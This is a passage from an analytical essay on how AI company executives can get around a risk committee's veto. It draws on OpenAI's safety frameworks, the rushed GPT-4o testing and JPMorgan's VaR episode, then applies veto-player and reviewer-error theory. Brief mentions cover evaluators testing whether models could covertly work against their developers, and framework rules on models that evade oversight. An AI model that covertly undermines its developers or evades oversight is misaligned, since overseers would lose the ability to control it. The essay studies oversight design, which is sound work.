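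Executives can also let a decision reach the committee but control what its members know. Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023, said that OpenAI had announced ChatGPT without warning its board. She also said that Altman had several times given the directors inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes, according to Fortune (2024). These allegations come from one side of a bitter dispute, though her fellow director Tasha McCauley also testified that the board doubted what Altman told it. If Toner is right, the directors could not have judged whether those processes worked, regardless of what they had the power to stop.

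Lack of time can have a similar effect even if executives hide nothing. Before OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, its staff had about a week to test the model for dangerous capabilities, according to a news report carried by the Sun Journal. An OpenAI representative acknowledged the tight schedule but said top executives fully supported the testing team. The team held practice runs in the weeks before the launch and scheduled human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars.

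The representative had also agreed a fallback plan with Murati and other leaders in April. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This was sensible because staff would have found it easier to report a bad result if it didn't force the company to cancel the launch. But the plan could help only if the tests found the problem within the week.

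The 2025 framework doesn't guarantee reviewers more time. OpenAI wrote that the Safety Advisory Group cannot "filibuster", meaning block a decision by dragging out its review. This rule prevents needless delay, but it also lets executives go ahead before the group has finished.

A company can weaken a review even more quietly by leaving posts empty. In the ten months after its restructuring, OpenAI added two directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to the boards of both the nonprofit and the public benefit corporation. Each runs a company that is an OpenAI customer, according to Not For Private Gain. The promised second seat for a director who serves only on the nonprofit's board was still empty when the Hugging Face attack happened in July, and it wasn't filled until September. The Safety and Security Committee also had no publicly known staff of its own. OpenAI met its deadline for filling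 the seat, so the delay doesn't show that it wanted a weak committee.

### JPMorgan's new risk model

A company can also avoid a veto by leaving the rule in place and changing the measurement used to apply it. The best-documented example is JPMorgan, which the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations examined in a 2013 report.

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare cash, had built up a large portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. The bank measured the unit's risk partly by value at risk (VaR), an estimate of the loss a portfolio should exceed on only one trading day in 20. In January 2012 the unit exceeded its $95 million VaR limit and pushed the whole bank over its $125 million limit. Senior executives temporarily raised the bank-wide limit to $140 million.

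At the end of the month, the bank began using a new VaR model for the portfolio. The unit's measured risk fell from $132 million to $66 million, though the unit had not cut its positions. The $95 million limit now allowed about twice as much risk as before, and the traders kept adding to the portfolio. The bank later found that the model relied on error-prone manual data entry and contained formula mistakes. It went back to the old model in May. The portfolio eventually lost at least $6.2 billion.

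After the new model lowered the measured VaR, a risk officer with a veto over trades that exceeded the VaR limit would have had no breach to act on. To stop the traders, the officer would also have needed a veto over the model. Staff in the trading unit thought the old model overstated their risk and had developed the new one themselves. A separate group at the bank reviewed and approved it, but at a time when the traders needed lower numbers. Silicon Valley Bank similarly lowered its measured risk by changing an assumption about its depositors.

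AI developers have to change their measures much more often than banks do, because a test becomes useless once every new model gets nearly full marks. A company that replaces an easy test with a harder one could therefore be improving its measurements or hiding a dangerous result. OpenAI says it has sometimes been cautious and treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. But since these decisions depend on holistic judgment, executives could become less cautious without changing the policy.

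### Clauses that let OpenAI relax its own rules

OpenAI can also lower its requirements without breaking its framework. If it can "rigorously confirm" that a rival has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, it may adjust its own safeguards, subject to the three conditions described earlier. It must also share information supporting its claim that its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's.

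The clause has a reasonable purpose. If attackers can already get the same help from an unprotected model, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model may inconvenience its customers and prevent little harm. But the condition that the change must not "meaningfully" increase overall risk is hard to apply. Suppose the yearly chance of a severe attack is 1 per cent, and a rival's release raises it to 5 per cent. OpenAI then relaxes its safeguards, raising the chance to 5.2 per cent. Executives could call the increase small compared with 5 per cent, while a critic could point out that it is a fifth of the original 1 per cent risk.

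OpenAI's leaders would make the final decision to adjust the framework, and they would not need the consent of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). If other developers adopted the same adjustment clause, the least careful company could lower everyone's standards, because each of the others would need to be only slightly more protective than that company. OpenAI's agreement with California helps by allowing the SSC to halt a release even if the model meets the company's thresholds. If the committee could act only when a model broke the framework, executives could remove its power by relaxing the framework.

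The rule for Critical models has another gap, because executives can end the required halt in development by specifying safeguards. In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on 1 September 2026, designated Astra its first Critical model in cybersecurity and set out stronger safeguards, but the framework update was still unfinished. Not For Private Gain complained that OpenAI was improvising the safeguards at the moment it needed them. OpenAI didn't simply ignore the rule, since it had paused some Astra work in August, but it wrote the standard for safeguards when it already wanted to release the model.

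### Is OpenAI's newer framework weaker?

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, and Not For Private Gain called it a "watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework. The table compares the group's four reasons with the texts of the two frameworks.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework, 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, 2026 | Is the criticism right? |
|---|---|---|---|
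| Critical capabilities | Halt further development until OpenAI specifies safeguards | No explicit halt to development; OpenAI won't deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable | Yes |
| Outside testing | OpenAI will work with third parties if it thinks a deployment warrants this and suitable testing is available | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain" outside input | Mostly, though the older promise is also conditional |
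| Safety Advisory Group | Approves threat models and assesses thresholds and safeguards | Makes recommendations; for more on deployment decisions, readers must consult the older framework | Partly |
| Internal use | Covers significant agents used only inside the company, and Critical models in development | Covers internal use only in some cases, for risks from models that evade oversight | Yes |

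The newer framework defines its highest tier for cyberattacks in almost the same words the older one used for Critical, but doesn't require a halt at that tier. This supports the critics on the point that matters most for a veto.

The newer framework is narrower about when work must stop, but it considers a wider range of harms. It covers far smaller incidents than the Preparedness Framework does. It also includes harmful manipulation, such as election interference, whereas OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025. It has a separate category for loss of control, although OpenAI describes most of its work on that category and all of its work on manipulation as exploratory. It has no clause about rival releases.

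OpenAI explains that the newer document applies parts of its approach to specific legal obligations, while the Preparedness Framework also includes practices that go beyond the law. This is a plausible reason for having two documents, because a company will usually promise less in a document if it can be fined for breaking those promises, and the Preparedness Framework remained in force after the newer document appeared.

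Only the newer document was written to be legally enforceable under SB 53, so executives short of time might follow only that one. If a model then reached the Critical level for biology during training, they could continue without a halt, and a committee waiting for a proposed release would have nothing to veto. To prevent this, the company could adopt a rule that the stricter document applies wherever the two differ and that only the committee can approve an exception.

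### Countermeasures and their costs

A company can make each route harder, but every countermeasure takes time or gives the committee more power over ordinary work.

| Way of avoiding the veto | Countermeasure | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying a decision as outside the trigger | The committee decides its own jurisdiction | More notices to read, and a committee that may expand its role |
| Splitting one decision into small ones | Compare each version with the last one the committee approved | More testing of minor updates |
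| Withholding or shaping information | Direct access to test results, staff and outside assessors | Staff time and a greater risk of leaks |
| Leaving too little time | A minimum review period that starts when the documents are complete | Slower launches of safe models too |
| Changing the measure or threshold | Committee approval, with the old and new measures running side by side | Duplicate tests and slower corrections |
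| Moving the decision elsewhere | Contracts that bind partners, and no access for them before approval | Partners may pay less or choose another supplier |
| Leaving posts empty | No new releases once a post has been vacant for a fixed period | One resignation could hold up a product |

Letting the committee decide what it reviews is the most important of these safeguards, because executives who control that choice can avoid all the others. Courts and arbitrators similarly often decide whether a dispute falls within their powers. The company could send the committee's staff a one-page notice of every planned release, major update and new internal use. The staff would have two working days to decide whether the committee should review the plan, and the committee could reverse their decision. Reading 200 notices a year at 15 minutes each would take about 50 hours.

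The committee might use this power to interfere in matters unrelated to safety, such as the price of a subscription. The charter or contract could limit its jurisdiction to the severe harms named in the framework and let the full board appeal to an outside arbitrator. The model's release would have to wait until the appeal was decided; otherwise executives could avoid the veto by launching while the appeal was pending.

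The company could keep the committee better informed partly by sending it documents that already exist. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI employees can ask for a summary of test results and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. The company could automatically send the committee the full versions when it sends them to the chief executive. The committee would then see the results before anyone had used them to argue for release.

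Outside assessors can check whether those results are complete. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, describes the terms for Apollo Research, one of the four organisations that began working inside OpenAI in November 2026. A team of six will spend four months examining whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. A committee would benefit from seeing the unredacted reports, since the company has much less reason to keep secrets from its own directors.

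A minimum review period would have been useful for GPT-4o. If the committee couldn't vote until ten days after receiving complete test results, executives would have to finish testing earlier or move the launch. Staff could still prepare marketing and customer support during the ten days. The period should restart if the company makes a substantial change to the model, but not for minor corrections to the documents. A tested fallback version, like the one OpenAI prepared, would let the company keep its launch date if the committee needed longer.

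Requiring the committee to approve threshold changes is not enough protection, because executives could still propose a looser threshold just before a model was due to fail the existing one. The company could apply looser thresholds only to models whose testing began after the change, while letting stricter ones take effect immediately. At JPMorgan, a similar rule would have kept the existing portfolio under the old value-at-risk model until the bank had compared it with the new one over several months. The drawback is that a mistaken threshold would continue to delay a safe model, and the committee would sometimes have to grant an exception.

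### Haste and bad faith

Someone who skips a review may be trying to hide a danger, or may have forgotten the review or misunderstood the rules. The reason matters for how the company treats them. The evidence on GPT-4o suggests haste more than bad faith, because executives determined to launch regardless of the test results would have had little reason to prepare an alternative. Microsoft's first denial of the India test looks worse, but the person who issued it may not have known what another team had done.

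Patterns are more informative than single cases. Suppose a committee receives 20 proposals, and the five that arrive late are also the five riskiest. If lateness were unrelated to risk, the chance of this would be one in 15,504, the number of ways to choose five proposals from 20. But risky models need more tests and their documents take longer to write, so an innocent explanation is more likely than that figure suggests. The committee should also look at whether executives reported the problem themselves, and whether they stopped when someone pointed it out.

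A company should withdraw or pause any model that missed a required review until the committee has reviewed it, whatever the reason. An untested model is equally dangerous whether someone skipped the tests to save a week or to conceal a bad result. If the committee had to prove bad faith before it could act, it would spend the first weeks after a missed review arguing about motives while customers used the model. Intent matters more when deciding whether to discipline employees, which the company should do only if they misled the committee or ignored a rule they knew applied.

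## What each added veto costs

A company that doubts its risk committee could give a second veto to someone else, such as the chief risk officer, the board of a nonprofit parent or an outside assessor. The second veto might stop a dangerous release that the committee had approved. It would also make other changes harder, including some that would make the company safer. How much harder depends partly on how much the veto holders disagree and partly on how often they make mistakes.

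### The room for agreement

The political scientist George Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, built a theory of vetoes to compare governments. A veto player is a person or group whose agreement is needed to change the policy already in force. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis 2000) contrasts Greece, where a new law needs only parliament's agreement, with the United States, where it normally needs that of the House, the Senate and the president.

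Each player accepts a proposal only if they prefer it to the status quo. Tsebelis uses the term "winset" for the set of proposals that all the players would accept. If the winset is small, they can agree only on small changes, and if it is empty, they can't agree on any.

Suppose a scale from 0 to 10 measures how fast an AI company moves. At 0 it keeps a new model in the laboratory, and at 10 it releases the model at once with few safeguards. The company is now at 0. Management's ideal is 8 and the risk committee's is 3, and each prefers whatever is closer to its ideal. The committee is now three points from its ideal, so it will accept anything between 0 and 6. Management will accept anything above 0. The winset, the range of changes both will accept, therefore runs from 0 to 6, and if management makes the proposals, it can get nearly 6.

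If a nonprofit board with an ideal of 1 gains a veto, it will accept only proposals between 0 and 2, so management can get nearly 2 at most. The winset shrinks more when the new player's ideal is further from management's.

A new player with an ideal of 5 would have made no difference, because it would accept anything up to 10 and the committee already refuses everything above 6. Tsebelis uses the term absorption for cases like this, where a new player adds no further constraint because its ideal lies between those of existing veto players. Most directors of OpenAI's nonprofit also sit on the board of its public benefit corporation. If they vote the same way on both boards, requiring both to approve a release adds little to requiring approval from one.

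### The right to propose

Management got nearly 6 in the first example because it made the proposal and the committee could only accept or refuse. If the committee proposed instead, it would choose 3, and management would accept because 3 is closer to 8 than 0 is. The right to propose is therefore worth almost three points. Giving that right to the existing committee would slow the company nearly as much as adding the nonprofit's veto.

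Once the nonprofit has a veto, the right to propose gives almost no advantage, because management and the committee would both propose nearly 2. Tsebelis (2002) makes the general point in *Veto Players* that the advantage of proposing shrinks with the winset.

He argues that the US Congress has more influence over legislation than the president for the same reason. Congress drafts bills, and the president can only sign or veto them. At an AI company, executives draft the proposals, so the committee is in the president's position. The committee can gain some of the power to propose by attaching conditions to its approval, especially if management has no time to make a counteroffer before the launch.

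### When the status quo is dangerous

Suppose instead that the company is already at 10, perhaps because customers are using a model with weak safeguards. Management would still prefer 8, so it will accept a slowdown, but nothing below 6. The committee can't reach 3, because even if it makes the proposal, the best it can get is just above 6.

The nonprofit's veto doesn't help, because the risky practice continues as long as the players disagree. Adding a veto for a less cautious player would make things worse. For example, a commercial committee with an ideal of 9 would accept nothing below 8.

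If the company is at 5, management wants to speed up and the risk committee wants to slow down, so neither can get what it wants.

| What happens if nobody agrees | Management proposes | Committee proposes | Management proposes, and the nonprofit also has a veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company stays at 0 | Nearly 6 | 3 | Nearly 2 |
| Company stays at 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Company stays at 10 | 8 | Just above 6 | 8 |

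A veto protects the default, whether or not it is safe. Tsebelis notes that "default solution" is a more accurate term than "status quo", because the old policy doesn't always continue when talks fail. A company can use this by making approvals expire. If permission to run the model with weak safeguards lapses after six months, the company returns to 0 unless the committee renews it. Management can then get nearly 6 at most, compared with 8 when the practice continues by default. But a useful service might have to stop because the committee was late.

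Placing all the options on a single scale exaggerates the danger of deadlock, since real negotiations usually involve several issues. For example, management might accept outside testers in return for an earlier launch. With two issues and two veto players, some such trade is nearly always possible. Adding a third player with different priorities makes deadlock much more likely, because a trade that benefits two players may hurt the third.

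### Evidence from governments

Governments seem to change policy less when their veto players are further apart in their views. In a study of labour laws in 16 European countries, Tsebelis found that these governments passed fewer significant laws, even after he allowed for how long each had lasted.

The European Union also reduced the number of vetoes. Before 1987, its member governments normally made decisions unanimously. After they allowed a large majority to decide, they passed hundreds of laws and completed the single market within five years. But they changed the rules partly because they wanted a single market, so the new voting system may not be the only reason for this progress.

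Vetoes also seem to preserve bad policies as well as good ones. Robert Franzese found that rich countries with many veto players tended to keep their existing budget habits. High-debt Italy went on running large deficits, while low-debt Switzerland ran small ones. Daniel Treisman found a similar pattern for inflation in 87 countries. Federal systems, which have many veto players, tended to keep inflation low in rich countries and high in developing ones.

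David Mayhew's 1991 study of the United States is harder to reconcile with the theory. He found that the country passed about as many important laws when different parties controlled Congress and the presidency as when one party controlled both. Tsebelis replies that a minority of 40 senators can block most bills, so the opposition usually has a veto even when one party controls both. This is plausible, but a theory is harder to test if its supporters can recount the veto players after a prediction fails. The review also dates from 2000, and Tsebelis himself chose which studies of his theory to include.

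### Legislatures and companies

Constitutions keep most veto players in place for decades. The US president can't abolish the Senate, but a company's board can abolish a committee by majority vote if nothing stronger than a board resolution protects it.

Suppose most directors of the company at 0 have an ideal of 7. If only the risk committee has a veto, management gets nearly 6, and the directors would gain about one point by dissolving the committee and choosing 7 themselves. If the nonprofit also has a veto, the result is nearly 2, and the directors would gain about five points by removing both vetoes. Adding a veto therefore gives directors more reason to attack the existing ones.

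Tsebelis expects something similar in politics, where a parliamentary government that can't change policy may fall and a deadlocked presidential system may give way to military rule. His theory applies best to companies whose directors can't easily repeal the vetoes.

Deadlock can also give staff more power than anyone intended. Suppose the safety framework is ambiguous and officers interpret it to allow a speed of 5. Management and the committee both dislike this interpretation, but they can't agree on another, so it stands. According to Tsebelis, the European Court of Justice made its most important decisions while governments needed unanimity to pass laws, and became less active after the rule changed. At an AI company, officers might use the same freedom to be stricter or more lenient than the committee intended.

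### A second reviewer

The players in Tsebelis's theory know what they want and never misjudge a proposal. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, studied reviewers who share a goal but make mistakes. In what they call a hierarchy, each reviewer sees only the proposals that the previous one approved, and the organisation accepts only those that everyone approves.

Suppose each reviewer passes 90 per cent of the safe releases it sees and 30 per cent of the unsafe ones, and a company proposes 90 safe releases and 10 unsafe ones. The first reviewer passes 81 safe releases and 3 unsafe ones. A second reviewer passes 72.9 of those 81 and 0.9 of those 3, so it blocks another 8.1 safe releases to stop another 2.1 unsafe ones. Adding the second reviewer is worthwhile only if an unsafe release does more than about 3.9 times as much harm as blocking a safe one (8.1 ÷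 2.1).

| Reviewers in sequence | Safe releases passed, out of 90 | Unsafe releases passed, out of 10 | Times more an unsafe release must cost to justify the last reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 81.0 | 3.00 | 1.3 |
| Two | 72.9 | 0.90 | 3.9 |
| Three | 65.6 | 0.27 | 11.6 |
| Four | 59.0 | 0.08 | 34.7 |

The break-even ratio triples with each added reviewer, because a reviewer is three times as likely to pass a safe release as an unsafe one. If blocking a safe release costs $10 billion and an unsafe release does $1 trillion of damage, the actual ratio is 100, which is high enough to justify even the fourth reviewer. But the company would then block 31 of its 90 safe releases, and it might go out of business before it benefits from its caution.

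Sah and Stiglitz also found that fewer levels of review are best when the initial proposals are better. If one release in 100 were unsafe, the second reviewer would be worthwhile only if releasing an unsafe model did about 42 times as much harm as blocking a safe one. A first veto that encourages executives to submit safer models therefore weakens the case for a second.

### When reviewers make the same mistakes

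These figures assume that the reviewers' mistakes are independent. If both reviewers instead relied on the same safety test, the second might have an 80 per cent chance of approving an unsafe model that the first had approved. The second reviewer would then stop only 0.6 of the three remaining unsafe releases, and would still block 8.1 safe ones if the reviewers' mistakes about safe models remained independent. The break-even ratio would rise from 3.9 to 13.5. If the second reviewer approved every unsafe model that the first had approved, the extra review would add only delay and mistaken refusals.

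The second reviewer might also defer to the first. If this happened in half of cases, the second reviewer would stop about one more unsafe release and block about four more safe ones. The break-even ratio would stay at 3.9, but the company would still pay for the review and wait for it.

Having its own evidence matters more for a second body than being formally separate. An outside assessor who runs new tests could be worth giving a veto, but a second committee that relies on the first committee's summary probably isn't.

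A company can also add reviewers without adding a veto. *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures*, a later note on these models, found that organisations usually lose efficiency by using a pure hierarchy or its opposite, in which any one reviewer's approval is enough. If reviewers make mistakes independently, three deciding by majority would pass 87.5 safe releases and 2.2 unsafe ones, better than a single reviewer on both counts. Two reviewers with separate vetoes would stop more unsafe releases than the majority would, but would also block about 15 more safe ones.

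### Delay and blocked improvements

Reviews in sequence also take longer. If each of three bodies has 14 days to decide, a release could wait six weeks, compared with two if they all review it at the same time. A sequence saves some work, because later reviewers don't read what earlier ones refused. In the example with two reviewers, they would read 184 proposals between them instead of 200. That saving is small compared with two extra weeks for nearly every release, so the bodies should normally review at the same time.

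Added vetoes may hinder small safety improvements most. Tsebelis points out that if changing a policy is burdensome, people won't bother with a change that makes them only slightly better off. An engineer who wants to replace a mediocre monitor with a slightly better one may give up if three bodies each require a safety case. Even if the engineer persists, three independent reviewers who each approve 90 per cent of good improvements will together block about 27 per cent of them (1 − 0.9³).

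The company can reduce this drawback by requiring different approvals for different decisions. Tsebelis gives the example of US monetary policy, which an independent agency controls even though ordinary laws need the agreement of three veto players. An AI company could let a single officer strengthen a safeguard but require several approvals to weaken one. Some changes might do both, such as a new monitor that catches more cyberattacks but misses more attempts to deceive users. A change should go to the committee unless the officer can show that it weakens no safeguard.

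### Diffused responsibility

Reviewers may rely too much on each other, just as staff may rely too much on a committee. The committee may skip a difficult question because it expects the nonprofit to ask it, while the nonprofit assumes the committee already asked it.

In the earlier example, one careful reviewer passes 30 per cent of unsafe releases. Suppose that adding a second reviewer makes both careless, and each passes 60 per cent. Together they pass 36 per cent (0.6²), more than the careful reviewer passed alone. They also block more safe releases. The second veto lets more unsafe releases through whenever it makes each reviewer pass more than about 55 per cent of them, because 0.55² is about 0.30.

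After a disaster, each body can also say that the other approved the release. Sah and Stiglitz suggest that people in important jobs often feel powerless because important decisions need many approvals, which makes each person's role smaller. If each body published its own reasons, it would be harder for either to use the other's approval as an excuse. The company could also give them different questions. For example, the committee could decide whether the model is too dangerous, and an outside assessor could decide whether the tests were adequate. But then neither would be a full second check on the other.

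### Ground lost to other developers

Delay does more harm when competitors are close behind. Sah and Stiglitz mention patent races, in which a project loses value if someone else finishes first. An AI developer that waits six weeks for approval may similarly lose business to a rival, and that loss matters to the public if the rival is less careful.

The benefit of one company's extra veto may also be small. Sah and Stiglitz call an organisation a polyarchy if it accepts a project as soon as any one reviewer approves. They suggest that an economy with many firms is roughly a polyarchy made up of hierarchies. AI development is similar, because any one developer can release a dangerous capability to the public.

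Suppose five developers have similarly unsafe models, and each has one reviewer who passes 30 per cent of such models. The chance that at least one developer releases its model is about 83 per cent (1 − 0.7⁵). If one company adds a second reviewer, the chance falls only to 78 per cent. If all five add one, it falls to 38 per cent. The first company to add a veto bears all the losses from its mistaken refusals and reduces the chance of an unsafe release by about five percentage points.

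These figures support the argument by Anthropic and others that developers should slow down together, and are a reason to prefer a law that applies to every developer. They are a much weaker argument against vetoes over training and testing. A veto that stopped OpenAI's cyber tests would have prevented the Hugging Face attack whatever its rivals did. The example also assumes that a second release adds no further harm, which is often false because five companies with weak safeguards give attackers more opportunities than one does.

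A leading developer is unlikely to lose its position because of one short delay, but delays add up. If a company releases four models a year and waits an extra month for each, its rivals may have the newer product for up to four months a year.

### When delay is the purpose

Defenders of extra vetoes can reply that they want the company to move more slowly. Tsebelis traces the idea to Montesquieu, who thought two legislative chambers protected liberty because each could block the other. James Madison added that the more the chambers differed, the less likely they were to join in a harmful scheme, so he would presumably have seen little use in two boards with the same members.

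Stability can be valuable. Tsebelis reports Witold Henisz's finding that growth and investment were higher in countries whose political systems made it hard to change the economic rules. Businesses can plan if they trust that the rules will last. Similarly, customers and governments have more reason to trust a safety framework if several independent bodies must agree before the company weakens it. The case for extra vetoes is therefore stronger for changes to the framework, which seldom need to happen quickly, than for individual releases.

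Even the power to delay can change a decision. Britain's House of Lords can't veto most bills, but it has killed some by delaying them until an election, according to Tsebelis. The House of Commons may therefore make concessions to pass a bill in time. Similarly, a committee that could delay a model's release until after a rival's launch might get better safeguards.

Extra time improves safety only if someone uses it. Suppose a month's delay costs $100 million and gives outside testers a 1 per cent chance of finding a flaw that would otherwise cause $50 billion of damage. The month is worth $500 million, five times its cost. If a second month offers only a 0.1 per cent chance, it is worth $50 million, less than it costs, and the company should stop waiting. A body that spends a month reading documents others have already read may find nothing.

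The company also has to be in a safe position while it waits. Holding back a new model for a month gives testers time before the public faces any risk from its release. But if customers are already using a model with a weak safeguard, someone could exploit that weakness during the month it takes to approve a better safeguard.
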